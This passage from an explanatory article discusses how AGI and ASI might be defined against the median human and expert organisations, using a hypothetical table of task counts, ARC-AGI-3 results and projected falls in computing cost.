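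The two rows for the median of all adults matter most for Genewein and colleagues' yardstick, because they differ only in how many tasks count as "most". On the looser reading, AI had probably passed the median human some time before Huang's post, and Astra was not the turning point. On the stricter reading, Astra's successes are nearly irrelevant. The result depends on the tasks on which it still does worse than a typical person, and a launch announcement is a poor place to find those.

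Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would read far less than people do and still learn and reason much better. Matching the median human, however the median is defined, would not meet this standard. An AI that had to read the whole internet to learn would fail it even if it then outperformed everyone at everything.

### Whether AGI has to come before ASI

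Genewein and colleagues' definitions imply that a single system can't become an ASI before it becomes an AGI, so no evidence could reverse that order. Any system that beats the best expert organisation on a task also beats the median human on it, so a system that does this on virtually all tasks has passed the median human on most of them.

The definitions don't prevent an AI from beating expert organisations on some tasks before it reaches the median on most. Imagine a list of 100 cognitive tasks and three systems:

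| | At or above the human median | Better than the expert organisation | AGI if 60 tasks are enough | AGI if it needs 90 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even system | 95 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Uneven system | 70 | 30 | Yes | No |
| Uneven system after fixing one weakness | 98 | 50 | Yes | Yes |

People tend to imagine the even system when they hear "human-level AI". It is an AGI, but it can't beat an organisation at any task. The uneven system already beats organisations at 30 tasks, yet it isn't an AGI by the stricter count. The AI of late 2026 looks more like the uneven system, although it probably beats organisations at far fewer than 30% of tasks.

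The third row shows why the time between the markers could be short. Suppose the uneven system is below the median on 30 tasks mainly because it can't remember what happened last week. It already has the other skills those tasks need, often at a level far above the median. When its developer fixes its memory, it passes the median on 28 of the tasks and the expert organisation on 20 of those. The last step to a strict AGI would then also be a large step towards ASI.

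Something similar happened on a small scale with ARC-AGI-3. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning tripled its score without any change to the model. Astra then went from the standard of a poor player to better than the median person on nearly every level, spending little time at a typical human standard in between. One set of games is weak evidence about work in general, but if other weaknesses disappear the same way, AI may spend very little time at the human level on any particular task.

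A strict AGI could also exist for many years before any system came close to ASI. The tasks on which AI does worst may have nothing in common, so that developers have to fix them one at a time. Passing the median human on a task also does little to match an expert organisation whose strength comes from running long experiments, or from having engineers who each know a different part of an aircraft. Epoch AI's test suggests that current models can struggle to produce even one good new idea when there is no quick way to tell which ideas are good. A long gap is more likely if such tasks are common.

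If AGI only requires matching the median adult on more than half of tasks, AI probably reached it no later than 2026, and the interval between AGI and ASI has already begun. If AGI requires this on nearly all tasks, the interval hasn't started and may be much shorter.

Some effects of superhuman AI could appear before AI reaches the second marker. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a search for a proof that cost $1 million in 2026 would cost about $1,000 in 2031 and about $1 in 2036. They argue that nearly anyone could then afford today's most expensive AI work, even if the best systems stopped improving. They therefore doubt that AGI will arrive as one great change, and think a series of changes across science and technology may be more likely. AI could outperform every specialist in some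 fields while still being too unreliable to trust with a full day of office work.
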